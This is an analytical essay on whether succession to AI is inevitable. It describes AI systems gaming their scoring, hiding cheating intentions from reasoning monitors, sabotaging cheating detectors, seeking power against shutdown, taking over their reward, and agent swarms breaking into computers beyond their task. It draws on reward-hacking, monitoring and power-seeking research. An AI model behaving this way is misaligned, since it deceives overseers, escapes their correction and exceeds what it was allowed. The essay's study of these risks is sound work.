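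The eventual solution might be to copy the human drives. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes suggests that the drives behind friendship and morality reward people partly for what they are thinking, not only for what they do. A reward function that imitated these drives would need access to the agent's thoughts. Curiosity rewards already depend on what the agent knows, but nobody knows how to write the equivalent for kindness.

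A critic on the same forum replied that people acquire most of their internal rewards during life, as Pavlov's dogs did with the bell, so we could talk to AIs and teach them before they become superintelligent. But the dogs came to value the bell only because it announced food, which they already cared about.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, is more pessimistic than Byrnes. In a written dialogue with Alexander about what makes a child take values to heart and not just comply with them, Yudkowsky thought that training an AI would differ from raising a child in several ways, and that matching the human case in one or even three of them would not be enough. Byrnes has suggested that if AIs had human-like social and moral drives, people might entrust the future to them as they do to the next generation, without knowing what it will choose. He calls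 this possibly the least bad option, and it comes close to conditional successionism. A commenter objected that powerful AI could do irreparable damage, whereas earlier generations could do nothing that their descendants were unable to repair.

### Power-seeking in optimal policies

Alexander Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah and colleagues formalized the worry about off switches in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states, always sees which state it is in, and follows an optimal policy, meaning one that achieves the highest possible return. They asked what such an agent would do under most reward functions.

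Suppose the agent can switch itself off forever or keep running and settle in any one of three other states. If each of the four states has a random reward, drawn in the same way, and γ is so close to 1 that only the final state matters, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The agent therefore switches off under a quarter of the reward functions and stays on under the rest. With 99 other states to choose from, it stays on under 99 percent of them. Turner and colleagues measure power, roughly, by the average return an agent could achieve from a state across many reward functions. They proved that optimal policies tend toward states with more power in worlds with suitable symmetries, where the options open to a running agent include a copy of those open to one that is off.

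The assumptions are demanding. No real agent follows an optimal policy in the real world, and developers do not draw reward functions at random. They could reward an agent most for switching off on request. But many ordinary reward functions favor staying on simply because an agent that is off earns no reward. A fitness agent, for example, can't record steps after its user shuts it down. The agent in the Alberta Plan would also earn no reward once it was off.

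In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many decision-makers that are not optimal, as long as changing their parameters can direct them toward different outcomes. But Turner has since cautioned against using these theorems as evidence of how trained systems will behave. The theorems show that avoiding shutdown serves most goals, but they don't establish which goals training produces or how well an agent pursues them.

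### Taking over the reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reached a more alarming conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They consider an agent that has to work out from experience what its reward depends on. A fitness agent, for example, would see its reward rise whenever its user walked more. The reward could be for walking or for the number the tracker sends, and both explanations fit everything the agent has seen. It can find out which is right by shaking the tracker once. If the reward is for the number, the agent no longer needs the user to walk, and its best strategy is to protect the signal from anyone who might interfere.

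Their argument has six main assumptions, in plain words:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
2. It understands what it could gain by learning more, and acts on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in bias toward the goal its designers intended.
4. The experiment that separates the two explanations is cheap.
5. If the agent has enough possible actions, some way of taking over its reward probably exists.
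6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable ones in a contest if winning is possible.

The contest arises because the agent can always make its reward a little more secure by using more energy and building better defenses, while people need energy to grow food. Cohen and colleagues think a catastrophe is likely if all six assumptions hold. Designers have the best chance of preventing the third and fourth from holding. They could build in a preference for the intended goal, if they knew how to write one, or make the agent lose a lot of reward by trying to tamper. Cohen and colleagues also saw promise in agents that imitate people or plan only for the short term.

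### Do trained agents pursue reward?

Turner's 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* also challenges the picture of an agent chasing reward. In many training methods, reward strengthens whatever processing inside the agent led to the action, and the agent need not represent the reward or want it. A fitness agent that earned its reward by coaching might develop coaching habits. If it never shook the tracker in training, reward would not have strengthened the habit of shaking it.

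Byrnes accepts much of this. He told a commenter that agents tend to want things that came just before reward in the past. If reward arrives whenever someone presses a button on the wall, the agent will probably want the button pressed. It won't necessarily want to break open the wall and short-circuit the wire, even if it knows how the wire works, just as a person can know how cocaine works and still refuse it. This weakens the case for the exact behavior Cohen and colleagues describe. But an agent that wants the button pressed may well seize the button, which would be no better for the people who used to press it.

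Another reader thought that an AI would learn not to coerce people early in training, while it was too weak to get away with it. Byrnes compared this to expecting AlphaZero never to discover a queen sacrifice because it first learned that losing the queen is bad. A powerful learner keeps exploring, and he expects it to find remote ways of triggering its reward, as humans did with ice cream and video games. His *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* presents a dilemma. If training keeps shaping an agent's desires to fit its reward, specification gaming is the main danger. If training shapes them only lightly, they depend more on accidents of the agent's history and on how it extends its concepts to new situations.

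Turner's argument also seems weaker for the kind of agent Sutton wants to build than for one that acts from habit. Silver and Sutton want the agent to plan with a world model that predicts the consequences of its actions, including reward. An accurate model would predict a reward of 1.0 a day for faking the step counter, even if the agent had never tried it. The agent might still reject the plan if its value function rated deception poorly, but its good conduct would then depend on a rating that nobody knows how to instill reliably.

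### Models that already exploit their scoring

Current models give some evidence about this, since their training includes reinforcement learning. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, compared with less than 1 percent for a broader set of software tasks. The model could see the scoring code in the first set, which suggests that opportunity matters a great deal.

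METR ran into the problem again in June 2026, when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The estimate depends on whether an exploited task counts as a success or a failure, and METR did not consider its figures robust. An evaluator who cannot tell how capable a model is will also struggle to judge how closely to watch it.

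Two other studies address whether training can remove the habit. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. This monitor caught about 95 percent of the cheating on coding tasks, compared with 60 percent for a monitor that saw only the actions. When the researchers then penalized the model for thinking about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped writing down its intentions, so the penalty taught concealment, as it had with the fitness agent.

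In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it misbehaved in other ways too. Asked to write code to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. The same rewards led to different behavior depending on how the model understood the situation, which supports Turner's view that reward does not determine what an agent wants.

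These results show that models find and use gaps in their scoring even after learning from an enormous amount of human text. They do not show that the models want reward for its own sake or would harm people to get it, although METR judged that the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their scorer worked. An agent trained almost entirely by reinforcement would get more practice at finding such gaps and learn less from the human material that Byrnes credits for the decency of chatbots. AlphaZero learned almost everything from reward but had no gaps to exploit, because the rules of chess are exact. The risk should therefore grow as such agents move from games to the jobs Silver and Sutton want them to do, where people can only measure success roughly.

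### Barto's engineering standard

Sutton agrees with the safety researchers that a badly chosen reward can produce dangerous behavior. He and Barto warn in the second edition of their textbook, published in 2018, that a reinforcement-learning agent can discover unexpected ways to get reward, some of them dangerous. They compare this to old stories in which magic grants exactly what someone asked for. They recommend adapting methods that control engineers have long used to keep machines such as aircraft stable while the machines adjust to changing conditions.

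In his warnings after the Turing Award, Barto holds AI companies to the same engineering standard. This demands much less than stopping the development of superintelligence, and people can accept it without believing that AI will ever take over. Testing before release would catch the boat that spins in circles, but it would not reliably catch an agent that behaves well because it knows it is being tested. Someone who shares Byrnes's fears would therefore need other safeguards in addition to Barto's precautions.

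### Bengio's AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio proposes to avoid the problem by not building agents. Bengio, Cohen, Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would generate theories to explain its observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would have no goals of its own to pursue in the world. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

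Such a system could also guard other AIs. Before a fitness agent acted, the guard would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block it if the estimate were too high. It could do this without any wish to be kind, because it would gain nothing from letting a harmful action through. In the step-counter example, the guard would make the trick more likely to be detected before it happened.

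Bengio's proposal has three weaknesses. A person could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and carrying out the answer. Many companies will also keep building agents whatever Bengio builds, because they want software that does things. The most serious weakness is that the system would learn mostly from observation, with people carrying out any experiments it suggested, while Sutton thinks a mind has to learn from its own actions. If he is right, the system would fall behind the agents it was supposed to guard against.

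## Is succession inevitable?

Sutton's prediction needs four things to be true: humanity has no unified view of how to run the world, researchers will work out intelligence, they will go on to superintelligence, and power will move to the most intelligent agents. He told Patel that all four "seem clear and sure to happen". Suppose someone finds them merely likely and gives them chances of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, judging each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four hold is then:

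0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.45

That is a little less than 50 percent. To be 99 percent sure of the conclusion, she would have to be about 99.75 percent sure of each claim.

These figures are only illustrative. If she had judged each claim separately, the chance that all four are true could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on how strongly the claims are correlated. It could not exceed the chance of the least likely claim. Succession could also happen another way, such as a world government deciding to hand power to machines, so 0.45 would be a minimum for the chance of succession itself. But Sutton calls succession "inevitable", and his argument supports that only if all four claims are close to certain.

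### Restraint without a world government

Sutton's argument assumes that humanity has no unified view of how to run the world, and that without one nobody can hold AI back. The first assumption is plainly true, and only something like a world government would change that. The second would be false if a few states and companies controlled something that every AI developer needs and agreed about that one thing. Countries that agree on little else have sometimes reached agreements this narrow.

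In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but both wanted few nuclear states, and most other countries promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to build a bomb. Inspectors could check because enriching uranium or making plutonium takes large plants that are hard to hide. South Africa even dismantled the bombs it had made. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined and then left. The treaty limited the spread of the bomb but came too late to prevent its invention, so it would be a poor model for preventing succession if one superintelligence in one country were enough to bring it about.

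Biological weapons are a more discouraging case. The 1972 convention bans them but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. No state openly keeps such weapons today, perhaps partly because a disease can spread back to the army that releases it.

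Restraint on human cloning has held best, although it has the weakest international rules, with only a non-binding United Nations declaration against it. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, and others cloned monkeys by a similar method two decades later, but no one has shown that a cloned baby exists. Many countries ban human cloning, most people find it repugnant, and it offers little profit or military advantage.

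Most of the reasons restraint was easy with cloning don't apply to AI. Each improvement in AI earns money, armies want it, and a company that holds back can expect its rivals to gain. Like biological weapons, AI is hard to inspect, because a data center training a dangerous model looks much like one training a harmless model. The most hopeful comparison for restraint is with nuclear weapons, because the strongest models need enormous numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. That limit would disappear if Sutton and Javed reached their 20-watt target.

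These cases show that countries can restrain a technology for decades without sharing a worldview. Preventing succession altogether would require restraint that never fails, and these cases do not show that this is possible.

### The attempt to slow AI in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that challenges the claim that nobody can hold AI back. Its 1,171 signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Sutton would agree, but the signatories treat this as a problem that people can solve. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, though they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

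In September Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, called for an actual slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face that July had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

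1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. But he argues that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* adds that governments may need to exempt companies from antitrust law so they can cooperate on safety. Amodei also warns that an authoritarian government might secretly break an agreement, as the Soviet Union did.

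President Trump rejected the idea within two days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also dismissed guardrails, writing that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, writes that Trump sees AI as a contest with China, that Congress is divided, and that strong legislation or global cooperation looks unlikely before a major incident. China also seems opposed, judging by the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, which has it calling the campaign a "Cold War tactic". Trump does not appear to have changed his position by early December.

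Both governments nevertheless took smaller steps that month. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to police themselves. The United States and China also agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the channel and noted that the accord recommends steps similar to his evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, so companies can ignore it, and the channel helps only after something has gone wrong. The talks do not seem to have produced any agreement on the pace of development by early December.

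The companies slowed themselves down, though not by much. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also from late November, describes its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models as having "a real competitive cost". Anthropic put off the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic said no incident had prompted the delay, and it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

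Amodei recommends that the law require a much longer wait, starting at 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he also wants regulators to be able to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. He argues that the rules must be compulsory because one company that ignored them could endanger everyone.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He had earlier compared AI companies to a driver speeding through fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop, not just slow down. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would then total 84 days.

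So the year's record only partly supports Sutton. Companies can evidently slow down without a world government, even when doing so hurts them somewhat, which is more than his argument would suggest. But their delays lasted weeks or months, the companies could end them at any time, and no government forced anyone to slow down.

### How many have to agree

Stopping AI permanently would require nearly everyone to cooperate, but one government might be able to delay it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones. It estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models, for example by training on the models' answers and copying methods that others have already proved. If American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese companies would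 have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks a delay on this scale would not be enough. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. America's lead is nowhere near that long, so China would probably have to agree to slow down too. He would pause AI research now to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate, and resume as slowly as possible if the talks failed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

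The estimates from ChinaTalk and Lifland are compatible. The American government could probably delay AI by some months on its own, but a delay of many years would take an agreement between at least two rivals. Neither delay requires humanity to share a view of how to run the world. Given how little people have agreed on so far, Sutton's claim therefore makes it likely, but not certain, that they will fail to stop AI.

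### Reaching superintelligence

Sutton's claim that researchers will eventually work out intelligence could be false if minds depend on something nobody can engineer, if civilization collapses first, or if a ban holds. The first looks unlikely, because evolution produced human minds from ordinary matter without understanding anything. Because the claim includes the word "eventually", a hundred years of failure would not refute it. It is therefore very likely to be true, but it gives little indication of which century researchers will succeed in.

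Sutton's forecast of succession may not depend on anyone figuring out how intelligence works. Developers built today's language models without understanding much of what goes on inside them, and they could build something far more capable in the same way.

It would be surprising if progress stopped once machines could do what people do. Nothing suggests that the human brain is the best possible thinker, and chess programs passed the best human players long ago. AI that can do research can also help build better AI. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. It also quotes Amodei as saying that AI cannot yet build its successor without people but could become "capable of it in the near future".

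A decision to stop is the most likely way for the claim that succession is inevitable to prove false, and OpenAI has now proposed something close to one. It wants "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned machine if it were far beyond their understanding. It says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future, and few statements from a leading developer contradict Sutton so directly. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each capability threshold, starting with evidence that people can still monitor the models.

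The proposal has two weaknesses as a barrier to superintelligence. OpenAI would raise its limits on capability as safety techniques and human abilities improve, so the limits would delay superintelligence but might not prevent it. OpenAI would also measure capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. This may work for language models, but an agent that learned from its own experience, as Sutton wants, could be very capable and still predict text badly, so limiting it would require a different measure.

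Superintelligence could be a long way off if companies and governments can agree on limits like these, but it is likely if they can't. The 0.8 in the example therefore applies to the case where they have failed to agree.

### Whether intelligence brings power

Sutton's claim that the most intelligent agents will gain power has the least support of the four. He told Patel that he likes the definition of intelligence by John McCarthy, a founder of the field, as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". If intelligence instead meant the whole of that ability, the most intelligent agents would almost by definition be the best at getting resources and power, which help with nearly any goal. But superintelligence would then be much harder to build, because researchers would need a machine that could achieve its goals in the world, not just think well.

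McCarthy's definition covers only the thinking, so Sutton is making a prediction that could turn out false. An agent also needs some way to act. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Chin and colleagues argue that this takes sensing the situation, deciding what to do, intervening, and having enough capacity to handle obstacles. Intelligence helps most with deciding. They point out that a farmer who cannot cook stays hungry after a great harvest, and a good planner with no money, staff or machinery is in much the same position.

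Among people, intelligence and power are only loosely related. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb did not decide where to drop it. Sutton could reply that differences in intelligence among people are small, and that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is a better guide, since chimpanzees now live where people let them. But humans gained that power with hands, weapons and large groups that could feed themselves, while an AI starts out as somebody's property in a data center that people power and repair.

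Legally, a machine cannot own a house or sign a contract for itself. When a company's software makes a profitable trade, the company keeps the money, so more intelligent machines may at first make their owners more powerful. That would shift power from some people to others, which is not succession to AI. An AI could get past this legal obstacle in two ways.

People might give power to AI. A bank that lets an AI decide on loans may do better than one whose managers overrule the AI, and competitors would then copy the more successful bank. The AI needs no legal rights for this, because people still sign the papers. They can withdraw their consent at first, but this becomes expensive once nobody remembers how to do the job.

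An AI could also take power without consent. The swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face in July broke into computers it had no right to use, though it was a long way from lasting power. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That would give it enormous resources, but it would still rely on people to keep the electricity on.

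Turner and colleagues' theorems on power-seeking also help Sutton's case. His claim is likely to be true of agents that pursue their own goals and that nobody can correct. For machines that people keep as tools, it is merely possible, and his argument doesn't show that people can't keep them that way.

### Whether, when and on what terms

Even if succession to AI is inevitable, that leaves open when and how it happens, and people who worry about succession care about both. The founder of a family business knows that someone else will run it one day, but she still cares a great deal whether that happens next month or in 30 years, and whether her successor buys the business or steals it.

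A delay of 50 years would be consistent with all four claims, and it would let many people alive today spend the rest of their lives in a human-run world. Sutton could accept Amodei's whole argument for an extra year or two without giving up his prediction.

The claims that succession is inevitable also leave open the terms on which AI would take power. AIs might hold office under laws that people helped to write, or they might seize power. Chin and colleagues observe that control comes in levels and always belongs to someone in particular. Power could therefore pass to AI in some parts of life and stay with people in others. For example, a town might let an AI run its power grid and still run its own schools. The town council might lose its say over the grid while the grid's owner kept one. People could also lose control without any AI gaining it.

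Some kind of succession, whether by machines or augmented humans, is likely over a long enough period. A takeover by separate machines against people's will, the outcome that frightens people most, is much less certain because it depends on choices people have not yet made.

### The danger of believing it

Peter Park and Max Tegmark, both physicists at MIT at the time of their 2023 paper, worry that talk of inevitable succession helps bring it about by discouraging people who might resist it. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* models a struggle between a movement that wants AI to help people and one that wants no limit on AI replacing them.

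The two sides fight a series of battles. The pro-human side has m separate parts and its opponents have n, so a side in many parts brings less force to each battle. The number s is how much stronger the AI side is overall. The pro-human side wins the struggle when its victories outnumber its defeats by n, and loses when its defeats outnumber its victories by m. In the simplest version, its chance of winning is:

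q = (1 − xᵐ) / (1 − xᵐ⁺ⁿ), where x = sm/n

In the model, if the AI side is four times as strong as the pro-human side and has ten parts, a united pro-human side has a 60 percent chance of winning. That chance falls to 39 percent if the pro-human side splits into two parts, and to about 0.1 percent if it splits into five. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is always best against a strong enough opponent.

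Uniting has a cost, however. An illustrator whose income is already disappearing needs help from a lawyer whose income is still safe, and the lawyer has to give up time or money now for a benefit that may come later. She will do it only if

benefit of winning × increase in the chance of winning > cost

where the benefit counts future years for less than the present. If winning is worth 100 to her, going from two parts to one is worth about 21. She will join if it costs her 10.

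Suppose she has heard that AI's victory is inevitable, and believes that s is 20 rather than 4. She then estimates the increase in the chance of winning at 0.05 percent, which is worth 0.05 to her, so she stays out. In the model, the movement can unite only if every member agrees, so one such person is enough to keep its chance of winning at 39 percent instead of 60. Park and Tegmark call this weakness defeatism. The other weaknesses they name are myopia (caring too little about the future), naivety (underestimating the harm), collaborationism (expecting to gain if the other side wins), and complacency (thinking the threat too weak to bother with).

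Park and Tegmark cite Sutton under both defeatism and collaborationism, quoting his 2023 talk in Shanghai, where he said that AIs would "displace us from existence" rather quickly and that people should "bow out when we can no longer contribute". This is stronger than anything he told Patel. Park and Tegmark call him a "particularly egregious" example of a collaborationist, and object that he got a partnership with Keen Technologies instead of being shunned.

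The moral criticism is fair where it concerns Sutton's advice, because someone who tells people to bow out is responsible for what would happen if they did. But the word "collaborationist" fits him badly. In the model it means someone who expects to benefit personally, whereas Sutton thinks succession would be good for the universe. Shunning him would also not show that his forecast is false.

The model also cannot show that defeatism is a mistake. That depends on whether the struggle is winnable, and the model takes the strength s as given. If s really is 20, the lawyer is right to stay home, because unity would raise the chance of winning from almost nothing to 0.05 percent. Park and Tegmark support their account with cases such as Napoleon's first Italian campaign and a packaging industry campaign that blamed litter on individuals. These cases illustrate how division weakens a side, but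 not how a belief in defeat does. The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike is more relevant. The writers could have decided that AI was unstoppable, but they struck for 146 days and won significant contract protections.

Amodei's record also suggests that such beliefs can change. Park and Tegmark cited him for defeatism too, because he said in 2023 that if everyone of good conscience refused to build AI, only people who ignored such scruples would build it. Three years later he was leading the call to slow down. He still considers a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, an argument close to the one Park and Tegmark objected to.

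Sutton defends his view as realistic. He told Patel that people who try to make the future good should also "recognize the limit, our limits". If AI will one day hold most of the power, it is better to prepare for that than to promise it won't happen. Preparing could mean working on the laws that will govern AI, or on what people will do when they lose their jobs.

But the cliff will crumble at the same rate whatever the mayor believes, whereas the future of AI depends partly on whether people think they can affect it. In Park and Tegmark's model, people who think AI is weak have no more reason to unite than people who think it is unbeatable, so a warning can help. Sutton's forecast might therefore prompt someone who had never taken succession seriously to act, as long as it did not also convince her that resistance was useless. He could achieve this by calling succession "likely" instead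 of "inevitable". His four claims support "likely" much better, and it leaves people with reasons both to prepare for succession and to try to change it.

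## Would cooperation protect people from far more capable AI?

Sutton's model for decentralized cooperation is human society, where neighbors with different religions and ambitions mostly live in peace. But neighbors are also roughly equal in strength, and a man who robs the house next door risks prison, revenge and the loss of his neighbor's help. Whether cooperation would protect people from far more capable AIs depends on how much of that peace comes from such risks.

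### The threat behind cooperation

Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, cheating earns more points whatever the other player does, so two selfish players end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3.

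Cheating is less attractive if they keep meeting. Suppose each player cooperates until the other cheats, then cheats forever in retaliation. Steady cooperation brings 3 points a round, while cheating brings 5 points once and 1 point a round after that. Let γ be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one, as in the return that a reinforcement-learning agent maximizes. Cooperation is at least as good as cheating if

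3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

which simplifies to

γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

So two selfish players can keep cooperating if each cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in computer tournaments around 1980, and the winning program cooperated first and then copied its opponent's last move. His result supports Sutton's hope that cooperation can last among players with different interests and no ruler.

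But every player in those tournaments could hurt every other equally. Suppose one player is stronger and still gets 2.5 points a round under permanent conflict. The threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.8, so the strong player has to be much more patient to do better by cooperating. If it gets 4 points a round from conflict, the threshold is 2, which no player can reach because γ cannot exceed 1. The weak player's honesty would then make no difference, since only the threat of retaliation kept the strong one from cheating.

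An AI that stopped cooperating with people today would lose almost everything, because people make its chips and keep its power on. Machines that did these jobs themselves would lose much less. An AI could therefore cooperate for years and then stop, without any change in its goals, because it had much less to lose from conflict.

An AI that cared about people would be safer. If harming them lowered its payoff by 3 points, then even as the stronger player it would get only 2 points from cheating and 1 from permanent conflict, so it would cooperate without any threat. Sutton hopes people can bring AIs up to find cooperation natural, and if that worked, it would protect people. But the protection would then come from the AI's values, so people would still need a form of alignment, which decentralized cooperation was supposed to make less necessary.

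### What people could sell

A party with nothing to fear from others may still want to trade with them. The economist David Ricardo showed two centuries ago that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a robot can write 100 reports or clean 20 rooms, while a person can write one report or clean one room. The robot gives up five reports for every room it cleans, while the person gives up only one. If the robot's owner gives her three reports for each room she cleans, the owner saves two reports and she gains two. Under this principle, called comparative advantage, people could in theory always find something to sell.

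People might not earn enough to live on by trading with far more capable AI. Nobody will pay a cleaner more than a robot would cost for the same work. If the robot needs one unit of energy to do her day's work, her pay for that day buys at most one unit. If it takes three units to feed, heat and house her, she can't live on her pay, even though every deal she makes leaves both sides better off.

Something like this happened to horses. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull plows, but on most farms their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

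Unlike horses, people own property. A woman with a field could rent it to an AI-run company for more than three units of energy a day and live well without working. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AIs to compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, which could make necessities unaffordable even as the economy grew. That would enrich the woman with the field and ruin a person who rented land from her. Even she would be safe only while the AIs respected her title to the land.

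### Contracts with machines

Legal rights could give AIs a reason to respect the law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who injure them, as companies already can. They recommend these rights to keep people safe, whether or not AIs can suffer.

They start from current law, under which a company owns its AI. An AI whose goals match its owner's by 40 percent is worth less to the owner than a replacement that matches by 80 percent, so the owner will want to delete it or rewrite its goals. The AI, expecting this, has a reason to resist. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

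A treaty between people and AIs would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts could enforce small contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, then do another job for more. In the model, each side earns 3 from every such deal, so after 1,667 deals the AI has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Because an attack would end this trade, peace could last even if people were too weak to retaliate.

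Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and say that including it would generally only mean more deals were needed. That is too optimistic, because discounting limits the value of even an endless series of deals to 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. At γ = 0.99, all future trade is worth just 300. With one deal a day, a γ of 0.9994 means valuing next year about 80 percent as much as this year, which a patient AI might easily do. But if people's work became a tenth as useful and each deal brought 0.3, the AI would have to value next year about 98 percent as much as this year.

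Fear could also lead the two sides to stop trading and fight, even if both prefer peace. Suppose trade is worth 6,000 to each side, but a side that keeps trading while the other attacks gets nothing. If a side thinks an attack is more likely than not, it does better to attack first.

The real-world evidence is encouraging but comes from people dealing with people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious violence today. In a randomized trial, Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Salib and Goldstein also mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which went after the richest Jewish merchants for their assets and badly damaged Portugal's trade. The merchants owned property and were profitable trading partners, but they had no protection against people who wanted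 their assets.

The proposal still has an advantage over treating AIs purely as property. A fine or a threat of shutdown cannot deter an AI that already expects its owner to delete it, but the risk of losing savings and contracts could deter an AI that has them. Salib and Goldstein accept that this protection fails once people have nothing left to offer AIs. They expect that to take longer than many people think, because AIs' time may be too valuable to spend on jobs people can do.

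### Whether AIs would restrain one another

If many AIs had different owners and goals, a superintelligence that tried to seize people's property would threaten the other AIs too, and they might stop it. Weak countries have sometimes survived this way. The great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839, and Britain went to war when Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, although the Germans still occupied most of the country for four years.

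Poland was less fortunate. Russia, Prussia and Austria were also rivals, but they divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795, partly to keep any one of them from gaining too much. Rivals protect a weak party when each would lose by its destruction, but they may do better by cooperating against it if they can share what it owns.

The AIs would also have to differ enough to notice one another's mistakes. Suppose five AIs check a proposed action, and each has a 20 percent chance of missing a hidden danger. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about one time in 3,000. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all five will miss it one time in five. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* adds that such a failure is hard to spot because the agents all agree. Sutton's many minds would run this risk if they shared a single design.

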